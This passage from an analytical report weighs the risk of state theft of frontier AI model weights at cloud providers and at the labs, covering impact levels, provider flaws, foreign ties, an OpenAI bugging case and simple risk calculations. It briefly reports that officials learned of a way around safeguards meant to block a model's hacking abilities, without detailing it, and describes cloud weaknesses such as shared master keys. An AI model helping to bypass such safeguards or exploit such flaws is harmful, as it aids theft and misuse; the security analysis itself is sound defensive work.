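Hyperscalers already offer the US government services closer to what a lab would need. The Defense Department sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the information they can hold. Levels 4 and 5 cover unclassified information that needs protection, including material that directly supports military operations. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

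| Impact level | Information | How the provider separates it | Who may have access on the provider's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Strong separation from other customers, usually through software | US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Stronger separation from customers outside the federal government | US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents |
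| 6 | Secret | Dedicated systems on a closed network | US citizens with a Secret clearance |

Work at any of these levels also requires a background check. At levels 4 and 5, the rules would admit a French engineer with a green card but not a colleague on a work visa. At level 6, they would exclude both. Level 6 is still below Top Secret, the level to which RAND compares SL5, but Amazon and Microsoft also run Top Secret regions for the intelligence agencies.

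A region is a group of data centers that a cloud company runs as a unit. Amazon's GovCloud consists of two separate US regions that US citizens operate, and Microsoft has a similar set of regions called Azure Government. Google meets the level 5 requirements mostly with software controls in its ordinary US regions. These controls restrict where it stores the data and which employees can support the customer. Separate regions make it harder for a mistake in the ordinary cloud to spread, but Google's approach gives government customers easier access to its newest machines.

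Microsoft's digital escorts show how a provider can undermine this separation. The computers were in the right place and the escorts typing the commands had clearances, but Microsoft still depended on engineers in China who understood the software. A separate region needs enough skilled staff of its own, or the provider will keep looking for ways to let outsiders help.

### Where the frontier weights are

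Amazon and Microsoft have put some Anthropic and OpenAI models in their government regions for agencies to use. The labs also run models elsewhere for ordinary customers. If the same weights are in both places, the protection in the government region doesn't help much, because a thief can take the copy from the less secure site.

Labs probably keep most copies of their frontier models outside government cloud regions. They don't publish a full list of where they keep each model, but most of their customers are companies and consumers, and government regions have less capacity and often receive new services later. Training mostly happens outside those regions too. Anthropic, for example, uses a huge cluster in Indiana that Amazon built with its own chips for commercial AI work.

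A dedicated cluster can be very secure without being a government region. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier labs generally rent whole machines without the provider's software on them and give the operator only read-only access to the operator's own systems. That is a better sign of security than a company being described as American. A lab that says its weights are "on Amazon" or "on Microsoft" has not disclosed whether GovCloud's staffing limits or the ordinary ones apply. The weights might not be on the hyperscaler's own machines, since Microsoft rents from GPU clouds.

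### Whether a GPU cloud could build the same

A GPU cloud could rent a separate building, staff it with US persons and give it its own logins and software. It would then have to persuade the government that the arrangement worked. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets common security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies buy, and an independent assessor normally tests the service against them. The Defense Department adds its own approval for each impact level.

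CoreWeave launched a federal business in October 2025 and announced that it would seek FedRAMP authorization. The announcement does not mean that CoreWeave is authorized, and an authorization can cover one service without covering the rest of a company's cloud. A lab can look up any provider in FedRAMP's public marketplace, which lists both authorized services and those still in the process.

A foreign-owned company can sell authorized cloud services to US agencies. SAP, a German software company, does so through a separate American subsidiary, SAP NS2. Nebius or Nscale could try something similar, although a foreign-owned company would also need an agreement limiting its owner's influence to handle classified information.

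Government approval is limited evidence of security. In 2016 Microsoft received FedRAMP authorization to handle some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It introduced the escorts around the same time, and federal officials later struggled to find anyone who had heard of them. FedRAMP also didn't design its tests for an attacker with a billion-dollar budget trying to steal one very large file.

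The hyperscalers' own hardware may be the hardest thing for a GPU cloud to copy. Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its main cloud servers, gives Amazon's staff no way to log in to a customer's machine, even for maintenance. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Most GPU clouds buy standard servers and have to build similar limits from other companies' parts. But Nitro does not fully solve the problem of physical access, and its protection depends on the engineers who write its low-level software, some of whom are in other countries.

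### Whether ordinary weaknesses matter more

In late November 2026 Patrick Wendell, a founder of the large data and AI company Databricks, wrote on X that some leading neoclouds (GPU cloud providers) did not understand the basics of physical security or of tenant isolation, which means keeping one customer away from another's data. He attributed the problem to poor knowledge and practice, and the passages of his post quoted in *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) don't mention nationality.

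According to Prior, Wendell had found only one provider that he would trust with customers' workloads. Prior infers that it was Nebius, because Nebius had told its shareholders that Databricks had chosen its cloud, but does not quote Wendell naming the company. If Prior is right, the Dutch company that used to be Yandex met Wendell's standard while American competitors did not. Even then, Databricks was choosing where to run its customers' work and was probably not testing whether Nebius could stop a top-priority state operation.

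Tests by Nanos and colleagues add detail to Wendell's complaint. One provider's monitoring system used a single access key that could read logs from every customer, including a national intelligence agency. Another provider had one key that gave full control of every server in a cluster, so an attacker who stole it would not need to recruit anyone. The testers also found at least one server whose provider had not protected the small computer inside the network card. A previous customer could leave malicious code there that would survive a complete reinstallation of the server.

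Hyperscalers did better in only some respects. Nanos and colleagues found that Microsoft's cloud was running NVIDIA driver software older than the minimum safe version in two environments, although it passed other checks that a weaker provider failed. All the big cloud companies have formal programs for outsiders to report flaws, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious. Together was the only GPU cloud the testers knew of that paid for such reports. Many of the failures involved shared machines, which frontier labs tend to avoid, so the results probably overstate the danger to a lab with a well-designed dedicated cluster.

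Whether these weaknesses matter more than foreign ties depends on how many of them the provider has already fixed. Suppose that over the length of a contract, a state has a 20% chance of getting the weights through an ordinary flaw and a separate 2% chance of getting them through someone with a foreign tie. These numbers are invented, but they show how the priorities change:

- With both problems, the chance of theft is 1 − (0.80 × 0.98), or 21.6%.
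- Removing only the foreign tie lowers it to 20%.
- Fixing most of the flaws, so that they carry a 1% chance instead, lowers it to 3.0%.
- Doing both lowers it to 1%.

Replacing foreign staff would make little difference at a provider with an unprotected master key. Once the provider has fixed its ordinary flaws, the foreign tie accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk in this example, so a lab trying to reach SL4 or SL5 would have good reason to address it. A foreign tie also remained a risk at Microsoft, where an engineer in China could choose commands for American servers long after the company had passed its security reviews.

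## How exposed the frontier labs are

A state that wants a lab's weights can target the lab instead of its cloud provider, because the lab keeps its own copies and controls who can access the provider's. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all employ foreign nationals and have taken money from foreign state funds. A lab that rejects a GPU cloud over similar ties needs a reason that doesn't apply equally to itself.

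### What the workforce figures count

Labs do not publish the nationalities of their staff. Just Security's 70% figure for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 study by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET took the 100 US-based researchers who published the most AI papers from 2010 to 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a score that rewards publishing many widely cited papers. After removing duplicates, it had 217 people.

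Few of these researchers resemble a lab's engineers. About 74% worked mainly at universities while publishing, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. "Foreign-educated" includes anyone who went to high school or studied for a degree abroad, so an American with a master's from Oxford would count. CSET did not establish anyone's citizenship. A ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70% of them, and perhaps far fewer, because many had spent decades in the country. The largest foreign group was 50 researchers from China, or 23% of the total.

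Newer figures cover authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and use the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for origin. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top researchers working in the US in 2022 had Chinese first degrees and 37% had American ones, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* repeated the study with more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference and found that the Chinese share of researchers working in the US had risen by four percentage points, which would put it at about 42%.

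Just Security cites a figure that is probably wrong, that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. Carnegie found that 69% of them work in China, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, citing data from The Economist, gives nearly 70%. The 72% figure also appears on a web page presented as MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which adds that only 11% stayed in China. Correcting the figure weakens the claim that most Chinese talent flows to the US, but American labs still depend heavily on the Chinese researchers they already have.

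Little public evidence exists about any particular lab. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg named the first 11 researchers joining Meta's Superintelligence Lab. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to a New York Times story reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025). Eleven star recruits are not a representative sample, but Semafor also reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. None of these sources shows how many foreign nationals can access the weights, which matters much more for theft than how many write papers.

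### Founders, offices and investors

Foreign-born founders are as common among AI companies as among GPU clouds. The Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025) found at least one immigrant founder at 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of leading AI startups. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was born in Britain. A lab with foreign-born founders would have trouble justifying a decision to reject a provider over its founders' birthplaces.

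The labs also employ people who are subject to foreign law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI opened offices in London and Dublin in 2023 and in Tokyo in 2024, and Anthropic has staff in London and Zurich. British authorities have the same power to demand an encryption key from a lab's researcher in London as from an engineer at Nscale. A lab can avoid this risk by letting its London staff use a model without giving them the model's files or encryption keys, but it could set the same limit on a provider's London staff.

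Foreign state funds own parts of all three labs:

- OpenAI: MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, joined its 2024 funding round. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, also chairs MGX.
- Anthropic: Singapore's GIC helped lead its February 2026 round. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority also took part.
- xAI: Its investors have included MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Oman Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Humain. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the testimony about SpaceX's Chinese investors using offshore vehicles now bears on a frontier lab too.

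The funding announcements list the funds but not the rights attached to their shares. Anthropic has since disclosed more about its voting rules because it listed on the stock market in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. An independent trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. Some shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, carry no votes.

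Under those rules, a foreign fund with 3% of the ordinary voting shares would cast about 1.5% of the general votes (3% of the remaining 49.9%). It could not outvote the founders or choose the trust's directors. It might still have influence if Anthropic needed its money for the next funding round, as Cerebras needed G42's business. But it would have much less formal power than Aker has over Nscale, where Aker holds 23% and no founder is guaranteed a majority of the votes.

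The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, which limits the influence of both MGX and Japan's SoftBank, which held more than a tenth of the company by early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore justify stricter requirements for a foreign-controlled provider than for a fund with few votes. They would find it harder to justify rejecting Crusoe merely because Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, invested in it.

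### What the labs claim about spies and insiders

The labs have become more open about espionage, but they describe their security measures more often than the attacks those measures could stop. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

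Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Its stock market filing warns of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and says state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. Another passage, as summarized in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), calls model weights high-value targets for state espionage. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that Anthropic has caught a spy. They do show that it sees insider theft as a risk within the company as well as at its providers.

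When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it excluded state programs that specifically target the company from their scope. It also excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined to include employees with access to systems that process the weights. Those are the people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still excluded states that use new chains of software flaws.

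Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security around RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for most other dangerous abilities. These recommendations are for future models and do not show how well Google's current weights are protected. No frontier lab has published evidence that it could stop a top-priority state operation, so a cloud provider that cannot prove it could do so is in the same position as the labs it serves.

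### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device during a sweep of a conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had led an engineering team at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage.

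*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. The room had no camera inside until OpenAI installed one after finding the device. The FBI says the new camera showed Alfozan returning on October 5 and checking behind the television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) calls his return a continued breakdown in security. That criticism is fair if OpenAI had already restricted his access by then. But the company was also coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, so investigators may have preferred to watch the room.

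The case may be linked to a foreign government. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued against bail by citing the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also alleged a Saudi military official bought plane tickets home for the engineer's wife and son. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that a court later released him on bond and that his lawyer looks forward to defending the case. The criminal complaint contains no explanation of what he wanted the recordings for.

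OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A hidden microphone could not have recorded terabytes of weights, but it might have picked up talk of who held the keys or which site would receive the next model. A citizens-only rule would have kept Alfozan out of OpenAI. Screening for foreign contacts might also have kept him out, if he had disclosed them.

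OpenAI's defenses also deserve some credit in this case. Its staff found the recorder within days of installation, while Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. A lab could reasonably ask whether its provider also searches for hidden devices.

### The June order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a test of a nationality rule at a frontier lab. The order, which Anthropic received on June 12, formally required the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

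*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were supposed to block access to the hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in a narrow case and could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted.

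That night Anthropic shut off both models for every customer but kept its others, including Claude Opus 4.8, available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order. The staff exemption for Mythos 5 followed on June 26, and Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

Politics may explain part of this. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and some observers quoted by Kahn saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, the June order is weak evidence of how dangerous officials thought the foreign employees were. Commerce also exempted those employees before it lifted the wider controls, which suggests it worried less about them than about other users.

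The episode shows that a nationality rule for using a model is hard to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company has to check more than individual logins. A foreign employee might reach the model through a coding tool, a shared sales program or an AI agent that sends requests automatically. A lab whose staff use the newest models to write code could have hundreds of such routes.

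Licenses would be slow too. Just Security explains that each application covers one person and includes a resume, and that the employee must stay away from the restricted work until the government decides. A lab with 500 foreign employees who needed a restricted model would have to file 500 applications. Some employees might leave rather than wait. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote in 2025 that he had left Anthropic partly because its executives publicly called China a security threat, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). The US kept Yao because he went to Google, but if an order covered every American lab, people like him could not avoid it by moving to another one.

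These drawbacks are a much weaker objection to restricting access to the weights themselves. Researchers need to use a model every day, but few need to copy its files. A provider's technicians don't need to use the model at all. Larkfield, the invented provider, could staff a site with 30 US persons without slowing the lab's research, and the lab could limit its own custodians in the same way. Just Security recommends that labs put such limits in a technology control plan, the kind of written rules that defense contractors and chip makers have long used to decide who may see restricted technology.

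The US government has also written a narrower rule. Zhou describes a Justice Department rule from April 2025 that restricts giving certain sensitive data to employees, suppliers and investors who are in China or have certain ties to it. It does not cover everyone born outside the US. But Anthropic warns in its filing that broad controls like those of June could return, last longer or cover more models. It also discloses that its export compliance has not always worked and that outsiders have gotten around its controls, so a lab that wrote a nationality rule could not assume everyone would follow it.

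### Whether labs can demand more than they meet

The leading labs are reportedly at or below SL3, employ many foreign nationals and take money from foreign states. GPU clouds can argue that it therefore seems unfair, and perhaps pointless, for these labs to demand that a provider meet SL4 or have no foreign ties.

Whether it is pointless depends on how much the lab gains from a safer provider. Suppose a state tries both targets, and its chance of success at one does not affect its chance at the other. The weights stay safe only if both hold out, so the chance of theft is:

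total risk = 1 − (1 − lab risk) × (1 − provider risk)

If the lab's own risk is 20%, cutting the provider's risk from 5% to 3% lowers the total from 24% to 22.4%. If the lab's risk is 2%, the same improvement lowers the total from 6.9% to 4.9%. These numbers are invented, but in general, the lower the lab's own risk, the more a safer provider reduces the total.

Providers can point out that the weak lab removes only about 7% of its total risk by avoiding foreign ties, while the secure lab removes 28%. If the weak lab's own staff can copy the weights unnoticed, it would do far better to fix that than to spend a year negotiating over a provider's shareholders. Halving the lab's own risk from 20% to 10% would lower the total from 24% to 14.5%, while halving the provider's 5% would lower it only to 22%.

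The labs can reply that the improvement prevents almost as many thefts at a weak lab as at a secure one (1.6 per 100 such contracts, compared with about 2). A weak lab would still get that benefit even if it were hypocritical to ask for the change. If the provider can make the change cheaply, the lab should ask for it regardless of its own defenses.

The case for strict demands on providers grows with the number of providers a lab uses. Suppose a lab with a 2% risk keeps copies with three providers, each with an independent 5% risk. The total risk is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95³, or about 16%, and most of it comes from the providers, even though each one's risk is fairly low. Cutting each provider's risk to 3% lowers the total to 10.6%.

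Long contracts are another reason for a lab to ask its provider for more security than the lab itself now has. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf runs for about 20 years. A lab with a 20% risk today may have a 2% risk for most of a lease that long. If it waits until its risk has fallen to ask for a separate building or a say over new owners, the provider may refuse or charge heavily.

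None of this justifies a flat ban on foreign ties, and the argument from consistency is stronger against such a ban. A lab that gives a vetted Canadian researcher access to its weights evidently believes that vetting and monitoring can reduce the risk enough. To refuse a Canadian technician at Nebius, it needs a reason to think the same safeguards would fail there. It may have one, because it can monitor its own employee directly but may see only what Nebius chooses to report. It may also need the researcher's rare skills, while another provider could supply the technician. The lab can fairly ask for closer supervision or fewer people with access for these reasons. But if Nebius agrees to equivalent checks and lets the lab verify them, the technician's nationality alone is a poor reason to refuse.

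### When the two risks are connected

The formula assumes that the lab and the provider fail independently, but they often share people and software. On a dedicated cluster, the lab's engineers may manage the provider's machines from the lab's office. A spy who recruits one of these engineers can steal the copy of the weights held at the provider without help from the provider's staff. Replacing a foreign provider with an American one would not make this theft harder.

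Shared software has a similar effect. Suppose the lab and provider use the same remote-access tool, which has a 3% chance of exposing the weights at both. Separate weaknesses add a 1% risk at the lab and 2% at the provider. The total risk is 1 − (0.97 × 0.99 × 0.98), or 5.9%. Switching to a flawless provider that used the same tool would lower the risk to 4.0%, while removing the tool would lower it to 3.0%. A lab that scored itself and its provider separately would count the tool twice and might still miss that it was the largest risk.

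A state can also choose its target. If it can accurately compare the two targets and attacks only the easier one, the total risk is the larger of the two risks.

| Lab's risk | Provider's risk | Total if the state tries both independently | Total if it tries only the easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 24.0% | 20% |
| 20% | 3% | 22.4% | 20% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2% | 3% | 4.9% | 3% |

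When the state picks the easier target, the safer provider doesn't help a weak lab, because the state would have attacked the lab anyway. It lowers a secure lab's risk by the full two percentage points. But once the provider's risk falls below the secure lab's own 2%, stricter requirements on the provider don't reduce the risk further until the lab improves too.

Real attackers probably fall between these cases. A top-priority operation has enough people to try several routes, but it can still move staff and money toward whichever looks most promising. That shift could cancel the benefit of a safer provider by raising the risk at the lab itself. A rise from 20% to 21.6% would be enough at the weak lab, while the secure lab's risk would have to double, from 2% to about 4%.
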